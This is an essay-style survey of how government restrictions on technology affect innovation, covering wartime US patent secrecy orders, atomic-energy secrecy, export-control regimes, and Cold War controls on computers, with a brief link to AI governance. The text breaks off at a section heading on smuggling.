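# Government restrictions on powerful technologies and their effects on innovation, from wartime patent secrecy to frontier AI

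## Ways of restricting a technology, and how their effect on innovation is measured

Governments restrict technologies that they consider dangerous, or too valuable to share with rivals. They have kept inventions secret, licensed exports, demanded proof of safety before use, and halted research or declined to fund it. Such restrictions may slow a powerful technology, push it abroad or change its direction. These possibilities are much the same for the atomic secrets of the 1940s as for the June 2026 order on AI models made by Anthropic, an American developer. The effect depends partly on which kind of restriction the state chooses. Measuring it requires a comparison with the course the technology would have taken without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

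Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get round the ban (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The modern American system of export controls began in 1940, when Congress authorised the President to control exports of military equipment and munitions.

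### The instruments

A secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing an invention and suspends the patent application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and must order secrecy if one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The order also keeps the idea from others, including domestic researchers who might have built on it. In peacetime it lasts a year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency can award at most 75 per cent of what it considers just. An inventor who publishes anyway, or files abroad without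 consent, can lose the invention and any claim against the government.

An export control bars sellers from supplying goods, software or technical knowledge to some or all foreigners without a government licence. Domestic customers can usually still buy the item. The Commerce Department has nine days to act on a licence application or refer it to other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Requests for more information pause these deadlines. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a general rule.

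A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, sets out the rule in *§ 734.13 Export*, which covers source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule binds universities and companies that employ or host foreigners. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it does not apply to permanent residents or to research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so it mainly affects proprietary work.

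Under a rule requiring approval before use, a drug company or reactor builder may do its research, but it may not sell or operate the product until a regulator has accepted the evidence of safety. The rule applies equally to foreign and domestic suppliers to that market. A moratorium halts the activity itself, for a fixed or open-ended period. It applies to everyone under the authority that declares it, but if scientists declare it among themselves, it applies only to those who consent. Under a funding condition, which is narrower still, a government declines to pay for certain experiments, or pays only if the laboratory follows certain rules, and researchers with other funding can carry on.

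### The two American control lists

The United States divides controlled exports between two lists, and which list a product is on can matter more than whether it is controlled at all. The State Department's munitions list covers weapons and related items under the strict International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Control List covers items with both civil and military uses under the more flexible Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Munitions-list exports almost always need a licence, according to Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About US Export Controls Economic Sanctions*. Whether an item on the Commerce list needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

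The two regimes also treat citizenship differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, notes that a disclosure under ITAR is an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, whereas under EAR it is an export only to the country of their most recent citizenship. A disclosure to an engineer who was born in Iran and is now solely a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada under EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

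Governments change which technologies fall under their stricter export controls. From 2013 the Obama administration transferred many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Between 2010 and 2018 the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56.2 per cent and Commerce's rose by 54.6 per cent, while the combined total dropped from 104,133 to 71,294, the Congressional Research Service reports. A rule that the State Department proposed on 1 October 2026 would also transfer most radar altimeters and some launchers, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List*. Much still remains under the State Department's stricter controls. The department decided about 25,000 ITAR licences, worth roughly $200 billion, in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General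 License, Faster Reviews*.

### How a restriction reaches research

The most familiar way a restriction affects innovation is by reducing the revenue that funds research. Research is largely a fixed cost, and each sale abroad helps to pay for it. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels describe how American policy came to rely on this reasoning after Japan's semiconductor industry caught up in the 1980s. Defence contractors were meant to win world markets and put the profits back into advanced research. A control that closes a large market therefore leaves less money to develop the next generation of the product. But if a firm can already sell everything it makes, its research budget changes little, because it can sell the goods denied to one buyer to another.

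The effect of a control also depends on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get the controlled item from suppliers outside the controlling country. Officials told Congress in 1969 that they would license whatever competitors already offered. Companies answered that buyers came to them because their product was better, and that they would lose the market for good if they had to wait for rivals to catch up. Both positions are reasonable, but the first requires checking whether a substitute already exists, while the second requires predicting whether the control will lead competitors to develop one.

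Restrictions also block the flow of knowledge and so hinder follow-on invention, meaning later inventions that build on an earlier one. The loss can occur at home or abroad. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences in 2019, about 4 per cent of all applications, and some 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. Those people were working in American laboratories, so a refusal would have deprived an American project of a researcher as well as depriving China of some know-how.

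Denying inputs restricts a technology more directly, because a laboratory that cannot get the machine, the material or the computing power cannot run the experiment. An American rule of November 2026, for example, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Such a rule works only if the input is a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers can make it and users cannot soon replace it. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, think that hardware sometimes provides a chokepoint, but that attempts to deny access to a technology made almost entirely of software will probably fail.

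Denial has a side effect called induced substitution, which is investment in home-made or alternative technology because a foreign supply has stopped or might stop. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed controls on weapons-related technology since the Cold War and concluded that denial slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and spurred them to develop their own technology. Substitution counteracts denial over time, so a study that ends two years after a ban will mostly measure the effects of the shortage, while one that ends after fifteen years may find a new competitor.

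Compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives an official estimate of 29.7 minutes for filling in the licence form, but other compliance work is harder. Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026) describes a supplier who has sold a component for years and receives an order for a version with a different mounting. Before accepting, the supplier must work out whether the old classification still holds, which takes engineers, lawyers and records of why the part was designed. If such reviews cost $100,000 a year, they would equal 10% of a $1 million research budget but only 0.01% of a $1 billion one. A restriction can therefore change which firms do research even if the industry's total research barely changes.

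### Effects on the target, on the restricting country and on direction

People who argue about whether a control "worked" often mean different things by it. Some mean that it slowed the rival's programme, while others are concerned with its effect on the restricting country's own industry and science. Krige and Daniels observe that debate has long centred on these two effects, and that from the 1970s the main American aim was to stay at least one technological generation ahead. Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the speed of both countries. If the leader advances ten steps a year and the follower eight, and a control slows each by one step a year, the control's defenders are right that it slowed the follower and its critics are right that it slowed the leader, but the lead still grows by two steps a year, as it did before.

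The effect on the direction of research is separate from both. Scientists who lose access to one method may work just as hard on another, so total spending and output can hold steady while the subject of the work changes. Measures of the speed of research will not show this change. The new work may be safer, or it may be harder for the restricting state to control.

### The counterfactual problem

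Measuring a restriction's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Comparing research before and after the restriction gives a poor estimate, because governments act when a technology is advancing fast, when a rival is catching up, or when a war has begun, and each of these would have changed the course of research anyway.

Difference-in-differences, the standard partial remedy, compares the change in a restricted group with the change over the same period in a similar unrestricted group. In an invented example, a government bans exports of a precision sensor to a neighbouring country. Some of that country's instrument makers depend on the sensor, while others of similar size and age use parts that remain freely available. The table shows how many new products each group launches in a year.

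| Group | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers that need the sensor | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Makers that do not | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −10 |

The estimated effect of the ban is a loss of ten products, because the restricted makers launched 130 and would have launched 140 if they had gained 40 like their neighbours. Someone looking only at the top row would conclude that the ban did no harm, or even helped, because that row doesn't show that the whole industry was growing.

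The estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, which could mean gaining the same number of products or growing by the same percentage. The unrestricted makers grew by half. If the restricted makers would also have grown by half, they would have reached 150, and the loss is 20 products instead of ten. The method also assumes that the ban doesn't affect the comparison group. If engineers left the restricted firms for the unrestricted ones because of the ban and took five products with them, both groups would have gained 35 without it. The restricted firms have lost five products and the country has lost none, but the calculation still gives minus ten, because it counts the five products both as a loss to one group and as a gain to the other. The result therefore doesn't show whether the ban slowed research or moved it elsewhere.

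### Cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Réka Juhász, 2015), a working version of an article published in 2018, studies a real example, Napoleon's closure of continental European ports to British goods in 1806. British goods still got through, but more easily in some places than in others. French troops held much of the North Sea coast, while Britain dominated the Mediterranean and, from 1808, could trade through a Spain in revolt. Goods that had reached northern France by a short crossing now took long detours, while southern France saw much less change. Northern cotton spinners therefore gained protection from British yarn that southern spinners lacked, for reasons that had little to do with cotton.

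Juhász measured the shield by reconstructing shipping routes from *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and calculating each French department's effective distance from London, with sea travel counted as far cheaper than land. The average rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres of land travel. The outcome is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 1803 and again in 1812, for 88 of the empire's 109 departments. Since every department received some protection, there is no untreated group, and the method compares larger doses with smaller ones:

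S(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + γ ln D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here S is spindles per thousand people in department i and year t, and D is effective distance from London. The term α captures fixed differences between departments, δ captures changes common to all departments in a given year, and ε is the error term. The main estimate of γ is 33.11. Distance enters as a logarithm, so doubling it is associated with about 23 more spindles per thousand people. The difference in capacity gained between a department at the 75th percentile of the shock and one at the 25th was roughly equal to the average capacity in 1812, with the more exposed department gaining more. Across the whole empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million.

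The checks are fairly reassuring. Wool spinning and leather, which were less exposed to British trade, show no such pattern. A faint pattern appears between 1794 and 1803, before the shock, but it disappears once Juhász accounts for access to large urban markets. The gains also lasted. Each extra spindle gained through protection by 1812 was associated with two or three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887. These later figures are less certain because they come from a smaller sample, in which the shock is a weak predictor of 1812 capacity by the usual statistical rule of thumb. In the published article, Juhász (2018) finds higher industrial output per head in the protected regions up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not afterwards.

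The blockade kept finished British yarn out of France, whereas an export ban keeps inputs and know-how away from the target. A ban on a finished product may both deprive its users and shelter local firms that might make it. The French result is evidence only about the sheltering, so it does not prove that export bans create competitors. Britain did ban the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers at the time, and the ban lasted until 1843. But it applied to every French department alike, so comparing departments cannot measure its effect. France had obtained blueprints and some British engineers despite the ban, but still had only an estimated 900 spinning jennies in 1790, against Britain's 18,000.

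Spindle counts measure how widely French spinners adopted existing machines rather than how much they invented, and protection did not raise the share of newer types among those machines. The counts do not measure efficiency either. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024), a later study of the same industry, stresses that new machines take time to raise productivity because firms must reorganise around them. Nor do the counts show whether the direction of research changed, as Napoleon plainly hoped it would. He disliked depending on imported cotton, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

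Juhász also cautions against applying the result too broadly. She told the American Economic Association for *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". The blockade is thus decent evidence that a country behind the frontier can build an industry quickly if it has the necessary skills and a stronger rival's goods become expensive, but it provides almost no evidence about the leading country's own research.

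### Surveys, market shares and patent counts

Studies this careful are rare, and most arguments about restrictions rely on cruder numbers, such as industry surveys, which tend to overstate the harm to the restricting country. The firms that answer usually want looser rules, and they have to judge from memory what would have happened without the restriction. A firm that lost an order after a licence refusal will naturally blame the refusal, though a foreign rival might have won the order anyway.

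Market shares also overstate the harm from a restriction when sales in the rest of the world are growing. If a country's firms sell 60 units in a market of 100, and later 66 in a market of 150, their share falls from 60 to 44 per cent even though their sales rise by a tenth. New producers abroad may have entered because of the control or for other reasons, and the dispute over American satellite makers is largely about which explanation is right.

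Patent counts miss most firms. *What do Firms Gain from Patenting* (2021) follows 24,523 companies in information and communications technology, of which only 432 received a patent directly between 2010 and 2017. Counts also depend on markets, because companies patent where they expect to sell. Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 30 per cent after it raised tariffs on China, and by a further 10 per cent over the next 20 months, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). Chinese engineers may have invented as much as before but had less reason to file there. Secrecy orders necessarily lower patent counts, because they keep patents out of the public record even though the inventions exist.

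## 1940–1954: secret patents and atomic secrets

On 1 July 1940, with France defeated and the United States preparing for war, Congress revived a First World War power that let the Commissioner of Patents order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Over the next five years the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, and it cancelled nearly all of them together at the end of the war. Because the orders had begun on different dates, they lasted for different lengths of time, which lets economists compare the effects of long and short periods of secrecy. They can't make the same comparison for atomic research, because Congress kept almost all of it secret after the war. The sequence of events still gives some idea of how long secrecy can hold back a rival, an ally and a country's own industry.

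### From examiner to secrecy order

Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed the procedure from the archives of the agencies that ran it. Each application went to one of 65 examining divisions, specialised by subject. If the chief examiner thought it concerned national defence, it went on to a special office, later named the War Division. The reviewers there came from the armed services' patent board, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research contracts.

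A single recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. The Patent Office then sent the inventor a standard letter announcing the order and suggesting that the invention be offered to the government. Inventors could not appeal, and they could claim compensation only if the government used the invention and a patent was eventually granted. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Lifting an order was much harder than imposing one, because all four agencies had to agree. That took two to six months, and one official admitted in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe".

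Secrecy orders covered a large share of new work in some fields. Of the applications filed in 1939–45 that eventually became patents, the orders temporarily covered 45 per cent in cryptography, 38 per cent in radar and 29 per cent in synthetic resins and rubber. In the peak year each of these shares exceeded 60 per cent. On 30 August 1945 the new patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, cancelled all outstanding orders with effect from 30 November, except where an agency objected. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

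### Firms that changed field or stopped patenting

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. The files also held about 19,000 applications that the agencies had reviewed and cleared. These are a useful check because any apparent effect of secrecy that came only from working in a sensitive field should also appear among the cleared patents. Gross left out patents from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, because they stayed secret after 1945.

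The obvious way to measure the effect on a firm would be to compare its patenting before and after its first secrecy order. But firms tend to patent in bursts, and a firm can receive an order only while it is filing, so this comparison would pick up the burst. Gross instead compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to how much of their wartime work had become secret:

P(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β(t) R(i) + ε(i,t)

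Here P is 1 if firm i applied for at least one patent in a given field during period t, and 0 otherwise. R is the share of the firm's 1940–45 applications in that field that became secret. The terms α, δ and ε mean the same as in Juhász's equation for French spinning, with firms in place of departments. All the firms had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. The table gives β in percentage points, relative to 1930–34, comparing a firm whose wartime applications in the field all became secret with one where almost none did.

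| Firms | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +17.3 | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without OSRD contracts | +8.6 | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With OSRD contracts | +18.4 | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −26.9 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | +13.4 | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |

These figures come from an extreme comparison. For a firm with half its applications secret and another with a tenth, the first post-war estimate implies a gap of about 11 points. Even so, the effect lasted at least 15 years after the orders ended. It fell on small firms and on firms that had no government research contract and so no obvious customer for an invention they could not sell openly. The estimates for contractors and for large firms are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

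Some firms stopped patenting in every field, at least for a while. The estimated fall across all fields for 1946–50 is also 27 points, and it is 61 points for firms whose pre-war patents were all in one field. Those firms had no other field to turn to, whereas a diversified company could move its engineers to work the government was less likely to seize. The policy therefore redirected research in some firms and may have ended it in others.

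The figures for small firms probably overstate the damage. The estimate for these firms was already −27 points in 1935–39, before any secrecy orders existed, though it is too imprecise to prove an earlier decline. Also, a firm whose only wartime application became secret has a secrecy rate of 100 per cent, and it is in the sample only because it had patented before the war. Many such occasional inventors would never have filed again even without a secrecy order.

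### Fewer inventions built on secret ones

Secrecy could also harm people who never received a secrecy order. Gross measured the loss of follow-on invention by counting later patents that cited the secret ones. Simply comparing these counts with those for other patents would be misleading, because the agencies chose important inventions to keep secret, and those patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

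Gross solved this problem by using the secrecy orders' common end date. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Secrecy delayed the grant of patents filed in 1940 by an average of 2.5 years, but did not delay those filed in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same class and filing year, then measured how the difference between them varied from early to late filings. This is difference-in-differences with varying treatment intensity, as in the study of Napoleon's blockade.

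Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited. Those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, as one would expect if the agencies chose important inventions. Long secrecy thus lowered the chance of citation by about 13 points. Overall, 86 per cent of these firms' patents were cited at least once. Contractors' patents show no such drop, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers. Patents that the agencies reviewed and cleared show no drop either.

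Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then closed. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared, but later inventors did not forget the original work. The loss was concentrated among patents that would otherwise have had one or two citations, rather than among the most influential. These results depend on the agencies applying the same standard throughout the war. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. If the rise means they became less selective, the true effect of long secrecy is larger than the estimate.

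Citations are also limited as a measure because the Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947. Gross therefore also counted how many later patent titles used each of 561 word stems that first appeared in the titles of non-contractors' patents between 1940 and 1944. Stems from secret patents of 1940 had roughly 60 per cent fewer later uses than comparable stems, while those from secret patents of 1944 had more than twice as many. The sample is small, but the pattern matches that in the citations.

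Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. The 1944 catalogue included none of the 45 terms from secret patents, compared with 50 of the 527 others. In 1946 the counts were one and 59. By 1955 they were six and 81, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Du Pont may have sold other products that did the same job, so the catalogues are clearer evidence of harm to inventors than of harm to customers.

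### Whether the secrets stayed secret

The orders seem to have worked. Gross tracked the new words through the full text of non-secret patents and the millions of books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade, while the use of words from the cleared patents did not. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words that became more common.

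This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, though military classification and wartime censorship must have contributed. It does not show whether spies obtained the technology, because they do not need to wait for publication.

### Less invention, or only less patenting?

A firm that feared secrecy orders could have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. In August 1945, officials worried that a peacetime programme would lead inventors to hide their work in this way. Gross thinks that research itself fell, because small firms reacted most, whereas large firms are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets. This inference is reasonable but indirect.

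Later secrecy orders offer firmer evidence. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime power permanent and added the annual renewal and right of appeal that still apply. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Since nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they examined the earlier patents that the secret inventions built on. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 other patents of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations before the order. If the secret invention had been public, some of the people who improved on it would also have cited the earlier patents.

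During the secrecy period, the predecessors of secret inventions attracted 40 per cent fewer follow-on inventions than the matched patents, and the shortfall continued after the orders ended. Firms outside the defence industry showed a similar decline. They had little reason to fear an order, so they more likely lacked the knowledge than hid their results. The case for a real loss of follow-on invention is therefore stronger than the case that firms under orders did less research of their own.

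Even so, the patent classes with the highest rates of secrecy grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that may reflect the end of military research. Gross warns that no clean comparison group exists for whole fields, so the total harm to innovation remains unknown.

Peacetime orders have been far rarer, though some academic cryptographers received them in the 1970s. Between 2005 and 2015, 5.8 million applications led to 1,171 orders. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, new orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in fiscal year 2024, when 6,471 were in force. In 2012 the patent office sought comments on extending secrecy to economically important inventions. Industry groups replied that this would discourage research or drive it out of the American patent system.

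### The physicists' own censorship

Atomic secrecy began with physicists rather than the government. In February 1939, weeks after news that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their results. This first attempt failed, mainly because Szilard could not persuade the French group under Frédéric Joliot to join. In June 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, set up a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers, with a promise of later publication under the original date so that their writers would not lose credit for the discovery.

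One of the withheld papers showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, recounts that German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publication could have corrected the error. This is as clear a case as the record offers of secrecy misdirecting a rival's research, though nobody knows whether Germany would otherwise have built a working reactor.

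When physicists withheld their results, they also revealed that the results were important. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

Secrecy also slowed the American project. Its managers practised compartmentalisation, telling each scientist only what the job required. The Naval Research Laboratory had a pilot plant that enriched uranium by thermal diffusion, and General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, knew of it in December 1942. The project did not adopt the method until 1944, after scientists had broken the rules to pass word of it. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without compartmentalisation the United States could have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. His claim is a guess by a fierce critic of the Army's rules,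 but the thermal diffusion episode does show that information failed to reach people who needed it.

### Knowledge secret from birth

The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Congress could not find a workable way to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

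Such knowledge is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official decision, and stays secret unless officials release it. The rule applies even to a private person who has never seen a government document, and who may have no right to share the idea with anyone. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law No. 585* (1946), as the Act is formally known, also revoked existing patents, with compensation, on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and barred new ones. Under an ordinary secrecy order, an inventor might still receive a patent later.

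The government has rarely had to enforce the doctrine against private citizens. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency the Act put in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused a similar request over an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government won a preliminary injunction, but it dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ruled on the doctrine, so its constitutional standing remains uncertain. The case also showed that silencing one publisher does not stop other people from working out the same physics.

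### The Soviet bomb and the British bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet bomb closely followed the plutonium design used at Nagasaki, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet agents in 1945. The 1946 Act came too late to prevent that leak. Compartmentalisation had not prevented it either, since Fuchs needed the design for his work.

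Spying saved the Soviet programme time, but the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without it. Soviet physicists had studied chain reactions before the German invasion, Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and an official American report of August 1945 described the main methods of producing the material. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any secrets from spies. On that estimate, keeping every secret from spies would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. Spying also could not solve the programme's hardest practical problem, which was obtaining enough uranium.

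*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI that draw on this history. In one, Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before such systems arrive. Other writers in the review put more weight on physical inputs and compare advanced chips to uranium and plutonium. The Soviet case supports both positions, since the Soviet Union got the ideas within months but took years to get the material.

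British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and their governments had expected the partnership to continue. The 1946 Act barred the United States from sharing Restricted Data even with them, which caused a substantial rift, according to the encyclopaedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Its scientists had brought home a good deal of knowledge from Los Alamos, but they had to build reactors and plutonium plants largely without American help.

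The Act probably delayed Britain, but it is impossible to tell by how long because the country was also short of money and materials. It also gave Britain a stronger reason to build an independent industry, an example of induced substitution by an ally rather than an enemy. In 1951 Congress allowed the President to share some information on reactors and the production of fissionable material, subject to advice from the National Security Council. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

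### Opening the atom to industry

The restrictions also shut out American companies. The government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country and controlled the research, so a firm that wanted to build a power reactor could not get the fuel or most of the knowledge it needed. By 1954 the argument for such strict control had weakened. Two other countries had the bomb, American industry wanted to sell nuclear power, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with friendly nations.

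The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and operate reactors under federal licences, though licensing itself later became a restriction. The Act kept the principle that atomic knowledge is "born secret" but made release easier. The 1946 Act had let the Commission release data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. The new test was whether publication carried "undue risk", which allowed officials to weigh a small danger against a benefit to industry. They also had to keep reviewing what they could release.

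Secrecy may have deprived the United States of an early lead in nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, two months before the new Act became law, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956. The first full-scale American station followed in December 1957. But government ownership of the fuel would have held companies back even if every document had been public, and cheap coal gave American utilities little reason to hurry.

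The restrictions on enrichment lasted longer. In the 1960s the Commission gave four companies permission to research gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, and then asked them to stop, which all four did. Soon afterwards Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, which built its business on centrifuges and in 2010 opened an enrichment plant in New Mexico. The ban on private work removed American firms that might have competed with Urenco from the start, but it was not the only reason a European company took the lead, since the American government continued its own centrifuge research until 1985.

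## 1949–2016: controls on computers, from the Soviet bloc to China's supercomputers

Congress could shut American companies out of uranium enrichment by itself, but the United States needed its allies' help to keep computers from the Soviet Union. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) reports that Britain, West Germany, France and Sweden had all built working electronic computers by the early 1950s. If only American firms had refused to sell, Soviet buyers could have gone to European ones. From 1949 to 1994, the United States therefore used a committee in Paris to coordinate its allies' refusals.

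### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and eventually had 17 members. It was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that this informality suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. Computers came under the industrial list. After China entered the Korean War, a related body, ChinCom, applied a harsher embargo to it.

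Every member of CoCom had to agree before the committee added an item to its lists or let a member sell a controlled one. A single government could therefore block an ally's sale or keep an item off the lists. Each government could decide for itself whether to sell the least sensitive goods, but to sell anything more advanced, it had to persuade the others that the item had lost its military importance or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use.

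During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of these exceptions a year. One allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington requested more exceptions, its partners did too.

Each member enforced the controls itself, and only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after they reached a friendly country (Galeev and Sastry, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*). The committee closed in 1994, partly because the allies no longer wanted to lose trade, according to Elwell's *Export Controls* (2000). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common list but no veto, and each member decides for itself what to license.

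### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union built the first stored-program computer in continental Europe, the MESM, which began work in 1951, two years after the first British machine of its kind and one year after the first American ones. The country then fell behind, which Goodman attributes mainly to choices made in Moscow. Soviet leaders saw computers as tools for scientific calculation, whereas American companies found a huge market in business records. The Soviet armed forces could have demanded better machines but did not make them a priority. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of their main military model and its transistorised successor over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

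By 1967 foreign computers were already far superior to Soviet ones, as Cappiello recounts in a University of Maryland thesis. That year the Soviet leadership made importing them part of its plan for catching up, and announced a new family of computers called Ryad. Five East European countries joined the project in 1969, and the CIA believed the partners decided that year to model Ryad on IBM's System/360. IBM had introduced the System/360 family in 1964, and its small and large models could run the same programs. A compatible copy could therefore use software that IBM and its customers had already written.

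Planners hoped that copying would save time and money, but the CIA memorandum *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* put the project at least three years behind schedule. The CIA found that Soviet industry could not supply enough integrated circuits and that years of neglect had left it with poor printers and card readers. Copying also tied the Soviet bloc to a design that IBM was already replacing.

### How far behind?

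The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the date of each Soviet product with that of the first American product that did the same job. A 1986 CIA report, described in Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, covered semiconductors as a whole. The Pentagon took its figures from documents that a KGB officer had passed to the West.

| Estimate | Technology | Soviet lag in years |
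|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1985 | Internal memory | At least 3 |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 |
| Pentagon, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 |
| Pentagon, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 |

The estimates for the mid-1980s differ partly because a first delivery is a poor measure of production. The CIA thought counting volume and quality would add at least several years to its 1985 figures. Western companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that.

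### Smuggling and the Toshiba sale

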